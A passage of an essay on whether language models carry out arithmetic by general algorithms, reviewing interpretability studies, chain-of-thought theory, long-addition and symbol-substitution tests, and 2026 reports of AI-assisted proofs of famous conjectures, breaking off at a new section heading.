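Enough heuristics together can be right every time, as in the pizza networks, so the contrast Nikankin and colleagues draw between heuristics and algorithms does not always hold. If a fixed set of tests, such as "odd" and "near 95", picks out the correct answer for every pair of numbers in some range, then applying them all is an algorithm for that range.

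By that standard, the models come close but fall short. On numbers below 100, Llama3.1-8B scores 98 per cent, getting about 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and GPT-J scores 80.5 per cent, getting nearly 2,000 wrong. These errors may be slips in carrying out a sound method. GPT-J's mistakes support this reading, because its helix would give the right answer if the last stage converted it accurately. A defender of the bag of heuristics can reply that there is no separate, perfect method behind the noisy votes, and that reliability is part of what makes something an algorithm. The distinction between competence and performance helps only if researchers can show that reducing the noise, without adding any knowledge of arithmetic, removes the errors. Nobody has yet shown this for a pretrained model.

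The limited range of numbers is a more serious problem than the errors. None of these studies found a repeated step, like the loop in long addition, within a single pass. The circles have periods of up to 100, and distinguishing larger numbers would require more circles or neurons. For answers that span several tokens, looking one column ahead is not enough.

These results count against the claim that pretrained models add only by recalling similar sums. They suggest that the models use an organised method for small numbers, which Llama-3.1-8B also applies to months and hours, but they don't show that the models have a general algorithm for addition. A model that writes out its working can start with the ones column and write down each carry before it needs it.

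## Whether arithmetic written out digit by digit counts

A model runs each token it writes back through all its layers. With 100 tokens of working, a 32-layer model can therefore apply up to 3,200 layers of computation in a row, each building on the last, instead of 32.

Researchers disagree about whether an algorithm carried out this way belongs to the model or to the text.

### How much power written steps add

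Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers that write out their working with Turing machines. They proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big)$$

*n* is the length of the input, and *t(n)* is the number of steps allowed, up to a constant factor. TIME contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in that many steps, and CoT contains those that a transformer can solve by writing that many tokens. The tilde means logarithmic factors are ignored. In words, a transformer can carry out any Turing machine's computation by writing about one token per step, and a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes *t(n)* tokens in roughly *t(n)*² steps.

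A Turing machine overwrites symbols on its tape, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how the proof that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine handles this difference. The transformer's tokens record what the machine wrote at each step and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

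The problems these transformers can solve depend on the number of steps they write out. Without any steps, they can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those solvable by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they gain little. With about one step per input symbol, they can imitate any machine that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can do long addition from right to left, using the carry as its state. With a polynomial number of steps, such as *n*² or *n*³ for an input of length *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

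Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no point at which extra steps stop helping:

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))\subsetneq\mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big)$$

This holds for any *ε* above 0 and any well-behaved *r(n)* that is at least *n*. For example, raising the allowance from *n* steps to *n*^1.01 makes at least one more problem solvable.

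Many of these theorems assume idealised attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

They also don't explain why written working helps with arithmetic. Addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do either in a single pass. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the obstacle is learning to do so. The middle digits of a product are sensitive to nearly every digit of both numbers. Transformers have trouble learning such functions because the weights that compute them stop working after even a slight change. Addition is easier because changing one digit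 usually affects only a column or two of the answer.

Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The networks succeeded at every length tested when they wrote out the steps but failed to generalise when they didn't, with the middle digits causing most of the difficulty. For a simplified type of attention, in which each component reads from only one position, they also proved that the working for the middle digit of a product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the numbers. This holds for any position codes, so labels that line up the columns, which help with addition, don't remove the need for written steps. Wei's small multiplying network needed no written steps, but it had to repeat its own operation more times for longer numbers.

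### A multiplication as text

The table shows 478 × 36 as a model might write it out, one line at a time.

| Line | Calculation | Write | Carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 6 = 48 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 × 6 + 4 = 46 | 6 | 4 | 68 |
| 3 | 4 × 6 + 4 = 28 | 28 | – | 2868 |
| 4 | 8 × 3 = 24 (tens, so start with a 0) | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 × 3 + 2 = 23 | 3 | 2 | 340 |
| 6 | 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 | 14 | – | 14340 |
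| 7 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 | 1 | 08 |
| 9 | 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 | 2 | 1 | 208 |
| 10 | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 | 7208 |
| 11 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | – | 17208 |

Each line uses at most two digits and a carry. The carry in a multiplication line is at most 8, because 9 × 9 + 8 is 89, so there are only 900 possible multiplication lines. These and the 200 possible addition lines are enough to multiply numbers of any length, provided the working adds each new row to a running total.

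That last condition matters in practice. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026), a small model learned a format that splits each number into hundreds, tens and ones, multiplies every pair of parts and then adds up to nine products in one step. The model got the individual products right but failed at the final addition, and its accuracy on multiplication never rose above 8 per cent. Accuracy on division by a single digit rose from 4 to 86.7 per cent when Kasliwal replaced a format based on guessing large multiples with ordinary long division. Kasliwal also changed the order of the training material at the same time, so the new format may not account for all of the improvement.

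Each line is a small operation, but the digits it needs may be far apart in the text. Line 9 takes its 8 from the result of line 3 and its 3 from the result of line 6, and in longer problems the network could have to find digits hundreds of tokens back. Learning the individual lines is therefore not enough. Kasliwal's model scored 0 per cent on four-digit numbers, which require no new kind of line but were not in its training data.

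### How models come to write out their working

Researchers first taught models to write out arithmetic digit by digit using worked examples. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues trained models on additions that included the digit and carry for each column. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a large model will write out its reasoning without further training if the prompt contains a few worked examples.

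Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward can depend on the answer alone, so nobody has to specify what the working should look like. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model would work digit by digit without being taught to.

The closest evidence comes from *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025). They trained small networks from scratch on multiplication problems, some showing the school method in full and the rest only the answer. When 10 or 25 per cent of the examples included the working, the network's most probable response was an answer without working, which was almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from about 0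 to 100 per cent in most cases, and the responses grew longer.

The networks had learned the method before reinforcement learning began. At that stage, they wrote out the working in about the same share of their attempts as in the training data, and the attempts with working were correct. A guess at the product of two five-digit numbers, without working, has about one chance in ten billion of being right, so nearly every rewarded attempt contained working.

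The researchers analysed the same process on a simpler task with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time. They proved that each round of training on successful attempts roughly doubles the odds that a response includes working. If 10 per cent of responses include working at the start, four rounds raise the odds from 1:9 to about 16:9, or about 64 per cent of responses.

In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and written-out working in only 10 per cent of the examples, the networks never learned to produce correct working, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward and failed.

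In these experiments, reinforcement learning made the model regularly use a method it already used occasionally. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether reinforcement learning can teach new abilities. Models without this training catch up with models that have had it if they can make enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training mainly brings out solutions the models could already find. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to multiplication with pretrained Qwen models, using numbers of up to 18 digits. But the ordinary text used in pretraining almost certainly included worked multiplications, so success on this task couldn't show that the method arises without examples.

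Models write out long calculations even without worked examples in the prompt. Amiri and colleagues found that the written working of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, grew at least in proportion to problem size. The evidence doesn't show that any model has invented column-by-column arithmetic. A proper test would be to train a model on text with no worked arithmetic and then reward it only for correct answers.

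### Removing the steps after training

Training on written working can also help a network that must later answer without it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. A network trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1 per cent of products right, and so did one with 12 layers. Another two-layer network started with examples that included the full working, and the researchers removed eight more tokens of the working after each pass through the data. By the end the working was gone, and the network got every test product right.

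The difference was in the middle digits. In 8331 × 5015, the answer's ones digit depends on a single product, 1 × 5. The hundreds column adds three products, 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, to the carry of 1 from the tens. The total is 19, so the hundreds digit is 9. The thousands column adds four products and another carry, which depends on all the products before it.

Under standard training, the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between, and its error on them stopped falling. Bai and colleagues interpret this as training getting stuck in a solution that lacks the necessary connections between distant digits.

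The successful network splits the work between its two layers. At each position in the text, components in the first layer attend to one digit from each number and store a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors there. This sum is closer to a record of which digits to multiply than to their product. When the network is about to write a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the stored information for the pairs that belong to that column. Bai and colleagues could also read each column's running total, including the carry, much more accurately from this network's vectors than from those of the failed one.

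To test their explanation, the researchers trained a new network without any written working but with the additional task of predicting the running total at each digit of the answer. It reached 99 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that the network already had enough layers and had lacked a training signal for tracking the total. The account of the storage system rests mainly on attention patterns and on what the researchers could read from the vectors, which is weaker evidence than a causal intervention would be.

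A network can thus learn to carry out a written procedure internally, at least for four-digit numbers. Amiri and colleagues expect this compression to reach a limit as numbers get longer, because they proved that the number of written tokens must keep growing.

### Small errors over many steps

A model is more likely to make an error in a longer written calculation. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) gives the example of 196 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, where the chance of making no errors is about 14 per cent.

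By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete many more steps. At 99 per cent accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. Sinha and colleagues argued this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), but they also found that errors are not independent, because a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier text contains them.

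Compounding also bears on the best-known criticism of written reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and reported "complete accuracy collapse" (quoted in Quanta Magazine). One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs, even when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

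Critics replied that the test had measured something else. Alex Lawsen argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could also write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. That program is good evidence that a model knows the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had complained that models could not carry out a method even when they had it.

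Accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model hasn't lost the method at some particular size. With *n* discs, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length. A solver that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right would solve 88 per cent of puzzles with 7 discs, 36 per cent with 10 and under 2 per cent with 12. However, a constant error rate can't explain the study's finding that the models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse.

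In *To Infinity and Beyond*, another team at Apple (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) showed how far a model can get by repeating a reliable step. They studied models with a fixed amount of memory, such as Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. Such a model can't write out arbitrarily long sums unaided, because it has finitely many memory states and so can produce only finitely many answers. The researchers gave it a tool that did no arithmetic but let it move pointers one position left or right and read the token there.

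After training on sums of up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The test counted an answer as correct only if every step matched long addition. After training on multiplication with a first number of up to ten digits, Mamba also multiplied 1,000-digit numbers by one- and two-digit numbers without error. Transformers with the same tool and training did not generalise far beyond their training lengths, and their best accuracy with one-digit multipliers was 79 per cent on 20-digit numbers. Both designs had the tool's pointers, which relieve the model of having to find distant digits, so the pointers don't explain the difference. Because the researchers scripted every step of the training examples, the experiment shows that a network can learn to repeat a procedure far beyond its training range, but not that it would devise one.

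### Computing a hash in 196 steps

In September 2026, Pai and Xian reported a test in which a model followed a long procedure, the MD5 algorithm, from instructions in its prompt. MD5 turns a text into a 32-character code called a hash. Changing one letter of the text changes the code completely, so knowing the codes for similar texts doesn't help predict a new one.

The algorithm keeps four numbers, called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and updates them in 64 rounds. Each round takes three operations, and four more begin and end the process, for a total of 196. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a tool for each operation. The tools did the arithmetic exactly. The model had to call them in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next.

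On one company's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. If errors were independent, that would imply an accuracy of about 99.75 per cent per step. But another 71 runs on those servers produced no code, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned the run during development. The success rate across all 105 runs was 20 per cent. On a second company's servers, the same model never produced a correct code.

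In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the exact arithmetic tools. It attempted each operation three times, and the majority answer went back to the first copy. Pai and Xian report that the two copies could compute the hash this way. Most failures still came from the copy that managed the sequence.

The model's most common new error was in variable binding. At the end of each round the four numbers change roles (the old *d* becomes the new *a*, for example), and the model got this exchange wrong. Several failed runs also skipped rounds 40 to 47, the second half of a block of 16. Random slips would not keep occurring in the same place, so the simple *pⁿ* calculation doesn't fully describe how the model fails.

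### Who does the calculation

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the text performs the algorithm. On this view, the network supplies only small, familiar steps, which it could produce by similarity, while the generality comes from a written method that people invented. But Lampinen's account of symbols as tools implies that a person who multiplies on paper is in the same position. Most adults can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, and on paper they rely on a method that other people invented.

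Text does nothing until something reads it and writes the next line. It matters, then, which parts of the work the model does.

| Case | Source of the method | Who orders the steps | Who does each step | Who checks during the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil with paper | Teacher | Pupil | Pupil | Pupil, sometimes |
| Tsilivis and colleagues' multiplication | Worked examples in training | Network | Network | Nobody |
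| Malach and colleagues' addition | Scripted examples in training | Network | Network | Nobody |
| MD5 with exact tools | Instructions in the prompt | Model | Ordinary code | Nobody |
| MD5 with two copies | Instructions in the prompt | First copy | Second copy | A vote among three attempts |

Neither the source of the method nor the ordering of steps distinguishes the models from the pupil. The network orders the steps in every case, which counts against the claim that the text carries out the algorithm, because choosing the next line turns small steps into a procedure. The model's choice also depends on what the text contains. When Amiri and colleagues replaced the working for an odd-or-even counting task with meaningless symbols, the extra tokens helped far less than real steps did.

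The models compare worst with a careful person at checking their work. The researchers designed the vote among three attempts. The second copy of gpt-oss-120b often detected its own arithmetic mistakes by comparing the sizes of numbers, but the first copy continued after leaving out eight rounds. A careful person who numbered the rounds would probably notice the omission.

The comparison with paper has another weakness. A person can read the same notes from any sheet of paper, but in the MD5 test the model succeeded only when its earlier reasoning remained in the part of its input that OpenAI's format reserves for reasoning. It failed without that reasoning, and it also failed, usually within the first 24 steps, when the researchers moved exactly the same words into its ordinary messages.

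Whether arithmetic written out digit by digit refutes the sceptical argument depends partly on what "the model" includes. If the model is only the network in a single pass, the text is an outside aid, and the fair comparison is a person without paper. If the model includes the text the network writes and reads, some of these systems do carry out general procedures, within the limits of their memory and reliability. A sceptic can choose either definition but has to apply the same one to people.

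The MD5 test is the strongest of these cases, because the model followed instructions without training on the task. But MD5 has been public since 1992, and the model's training data very likely included descriptions of it. A hash function invented for the test would show more clearly whether a model can carry out a procedure it has not seen before.

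## Whether the skill reaches longer numbers, changed notation and new mathematics

A problem can be new to a language model because it is unusually long, uses unfamiliar symbols, or has never been solved. Large deployed models have done badly on long sums and sums in unfamiliar symbols, as sceptics would expect. But models of the same general type have solved famous open problems, which is hard to explain if they can only imitate their training text.

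### Sums of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google reported how well leading models from the previous two years add long numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave the models 100 random pairs of numbers with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked leniently, counting a response as correct if any number in it was the right total.

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most of them made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and made errors only when it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

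Most wrong answers followed one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about once in 50,000 times.

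In a close-carry error, the model gets the carry wrong in a column that totals 9 or 10, the totals on either side of the point where a carry becomes necessary. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column totals 10, and a model that fails to carry the 1 starts its answer with a 3 instead of a 4. In 23 + 46 = 69, the ones column totals 9, and a model that carries anyway starts its answer with a 7 instead of a 6.

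Together, these patterns account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while Gemini's and GPT-5's were mostly misalignments. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

The misalignments seem to depend partly on how models receive numbers. GPT-5, which receives digits in groups of three from the left, was clearly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to group digits in the same way, and its misaligned answers, like GPT-4o's, were most often off by exactly three places. The Gemini and Gemma models appear to receive digits one at a time, and their misaligned answers were usually off by one place. These models made more misalignment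 errors overall, so grouping digits in threes is not simply a disadvantage.

The two numbers in each test sum had the same length, which should have made them easy to line up. But every model except GPT-5 tended to misalign them in the same direction, treating the first number as longer. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually write the longer number first. If they are right, a habit in the training text affected how the models lined up the columns, whereas a rule in the strict sense would not depend on such habits.

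The carry errors look more like independent failures. The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these carries a model got right before its first mistake. The counts were close to those expected if the model had the same chance of failing at each close carry, regardless of the earlier ones. A 5 per cent chance of failure at each would lead to mistakes in more than half of these sums. The match was best for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than this predicts.

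### Careless addition or a different method

Long addition requires lining up columns and passing on carries, and most of the errors occur in these steps. We would not expect a system that copied the answers to similar sums to produce the correct opening digits of a shifted sum, or to get a 75-digit answer almost entirely right but miss one carry. A clerk who knows long addition but occasionally slips would also make errors at a steady rate. On this reading, the models have the competence to add and fall short only in performance.

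But a careless clerk would make carry errors in different places than the models did. In long addition, a column total of 10 is no harder than a total of 14, since both require carrying a one, so a clerk should forget to carry about equally often in each case. The models failed to carry at a total of 10 much more often than at any higher total. We would expect this from a system that estimates the total and compares it with a threshold, because a small error in the estimate can turn 10 into 9 but not 14 into 9. Anthropic found a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of a sum in this way.

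Another possible cause is that the models look only one column ahead, as Baeumel and colleagues found in smaller models. This would also produce errors at totals of 9 and 10, but only when the column's own digits add up to 9.

| Sum of the column's two digits | Carry in | Column total | What a model knows if it looks only at these two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | It can't tell whether to carry |
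| 9 | 1 | 10 | It can't tell whether to carry |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | It never needs to carry |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | It always needs to carry |

A model that estimates totals should have trouble in all four cases. Bie and colleagues count the cases together, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Neither explanation describes the school method, in which the pupil always knows the incoming carry.

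More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither pattern. GPT-J's errors of exactly ten also showed that a mistake can look like a missed carry even when the method that produced it doesn't carry. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add and instead use error-prone strategies. This seems fair, but the errors also count against the idea that models answer long sums by comparing them with whole sums they have seen. The models seem to work with columns and carries, but imprecisely.

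All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 add. Bie and colleagues predicted that making models larger would probably not solve the problem, because even the largest ones made many mistakes on long numbers. Their prediction doesn't cover other changes to the models. The instruction to write only the answer also discouraged the written working that makes long sums easier, although some of the models can reason before they reply.

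### The same sums in other symbols

Long addition works in any number base. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches 9, so 27 + 62 is 100. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models two-digit sums in several bases. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 but much less accurate in the others. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity seemed to matter even among bases other than 10.

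Yan and colleagues kept base 10 but replaced the digits with letters. In their example, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 478 + 356 = 834 becomes hyr + ive = rih. The prompt contained the sum of every pair of letters, instructions for adding from right to left with carries, and two worked examples. A person could follow these instructions without realising that the letters stood for digits.

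The table shows the percentage of sums that some of the models got right. The numbers had up to 20 digits.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.2 | 27.2 |

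These results are strong evidence that the models' skill at addition depended on ordinary digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfect with digits but wrong more than 90% of the time with letters, even though the prompt contained everything it needed.

The scores exaggerate the difference because errors in individual columns compound over a long sum. A model that handled 80 per cent of columns correctly would get only about 7 per cent of twelve-letter sums right. Still, 80 per cent per column is far worse than these models manage with digits. Letters written without spaces may also be split into irregular tokens, so part of the difficulty could be separating the letters rather than adding them.

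The low scores with letters may also be partly due to the instructions. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, did worse on ordinary sums when the prompt explained long addition and gave examples. It handled carries correctly 74 per cent of the time without the explanation, and between 38 and 55 per cent of the time with it. We wouldn't expect an explanation to have this effect on a person who understood the rules.

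Other experiments with Qwen2.5-7B show more directly that it relied on familiar digits. On sums of up to three digits, it got 55 per cent right when letters stood for digits, but only 1 per cent when digits stood for other digits (0 meant 1, for example). The usual meanings of the digits evidently interfered with the new ones. Training the model on ordinary sums raised its accuracy with digits from 83 to 97 per cent but did not help with letters, where its accuracy fell from 0.6 per cent to zero.

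Models trained to reason at length did better with letters, though not always by much. In the clearest comparison, Llama 70B's accuracy with letters rose from 4 to 27 per cent after training on reasoning text from another model, DeepSeek-R1, although its accuracy with digits fell slightly. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved only from 9 to 11 per cent when it reasoned first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 56 per cent, but a model that fully separated the rules of addition from the symbols should do about as well with letters as with digits.

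These tests also cover only models from 2025 and earlier. Newer models have made great progress on ARC's puzzles, which also require applying unfamiliar rules to arbitrary symbols, so they would probably add letters much better. But the puzzles don't test addition, so they can't show whether the gap between digits and letters has closed.

### The same sums in a different order

Anyone who knows how to add should do about equally well on 478 + 356 and 356 + 478. Yan and colleagues tested this on several Llama and Qwen models with 50,000 pairs of numbers, trying each order ten times. Llama 3.3 70B got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of the ten attempts for 5,086 pairs, and in all ten for 1,771 pairs.

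Random slips can't explain those 1,771 pairs. Even if the model had a 50 per cent chance of getting either order right, a pair would split in this way in all ten attempts only about once in 500,000 times, so we would expect none among 50,000 pairs. Something about the order affected the answer, as it did in the misaligned sums that Bie and colleagues studied. Large models don't all share this weakness to the same degree, since Qwen2.5-72B was much more consistent, with only 25 such pairs.

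Yan and colleagues also report that many models did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits than on numbers of 8 to 10. They take this as a sign that the models use separate shortcuts for different lengths, since a single procedure should not become more accurate as the sum gets longer. The way digits are grouped into tokens could also explain the result. In Bie and colleagues' test, GPT-5's accuracy also rose and fell with length, in a pattern that matched the grouping of digits into threes.

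### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an open problem can't be in a model's training text. In 2026, language models solved several such problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A standard quantity from calculus shows whether such formulas can be undone near a given point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity has the same non-zero value everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the original ones. Fortune (2026) credited the counterexample to the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It is short enough to fit in a tweet, but the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Infinite Faculty, wrote that its construction looked "like a massive miracle" and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find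 it.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) published the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI model, and thought many of its citations were irrelevant. But she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long code and short code that researchers already knew.

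On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits the error in a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, so a computer can check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement, and several independent programs to check the proof itself.

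### What recombination can explain

Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for systems that string together probable words without understanding them. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and later explained this to readers who had taken it seriously.

These results refute the claim that models can only repeat answers from their training text. The weaker claim that models only recombine ideas they have read may well be true of the new proofs, but recombining known ideas can produce new mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human proofs also build on earlier work. At the level of single steps, every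 proof in Lean combines a few basic rules. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The claim is an interesting limit on language models only if it means that they can only make combinations close to those in their training text. Moshkovitz, an expert in the field, did not recognise the central construction, which counts against this. So does the number theorist Arul Shankar's remark, quoted in Physics World, crediting current models with "original ingenious ideas". Neither comment is decisive, because Moshkovitz was describing her first reading on the night of the release and Shankar's remark comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

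The Riemann proof could provide better evidence once mathematicians understand it. In March 2026, Tao said that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026). Williams's article, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell what new ideas it offers. Rubinstein has begun a more readable version with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses, although the Lean code does prove the theorem.

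We therefore don't yet know how far the proof departs from earlier mathematics. But the results rule out one version of the claim that language models generalise by similarity, in which a model can only handle a whole problem the way it has seen similar problems handled. Such a model would respond to a famous open problem as the training text does, by describing failed attempts. A model that finds a proof could still use similarity to choose each step.

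### How critics have responded

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that people had misread it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Claude also relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Most fields have no such library and no comparable way to check an answer. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a triumph of brute force that led to little else.

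Marcus is right that the proof was a joint achievement, so we can't credit all of its originality to the model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus's objection is weaker against OpenAI's October results, because Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt.

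The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue was built to play chess, but, as Infinite Faculty points out, general-purpose language models found the Jacobian counterexample and solved the unit distance problem, a geometry question that had been open for about 80 years. Marcus may still be right that success in mathematics will not spread to fields where answers are hard to check, which Williams also considers possible. That would limit the range of fields where the models are useful, but it would not show that they lack abstract procedures in mathematics.

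Marcus's point about Lean also supports his long-standing preference for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols, and that making them larger is not enough. Infinite Faculty rejects this reading of the mathematical results. It argues that a model using symbolic software is like a mathematician using an algebra program, and that the ability to see promising paths to a solution still comes from the network. Both sides can agree on how the proofs were produced, but they disagree, as they do about written working, on whether to credit the network alone or the whole system.

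The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that we know how to interpret such successes. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people questioning it.

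Like the horse's questioners, a mathematician who guides a model for months could give it hints without meaning to. But the questioners knew the answers, and nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge could have hinted at a promising direction but not at a finished proof. Mitchell's warning applies better to ordinary tests, where a high score on familiar sums can hide a dependence on familiar digits.

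Other objections are about what counts as mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people understanding, and that 17 million lines of code don't. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who said AI isn't creative because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström saw this as moving the goalposts. Millions of people can do long addition, for example, though very few have posed a question that good, so these objections don't bear on whether a model can follow or discover a general procedure.

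### Proving theorems and missing a carry

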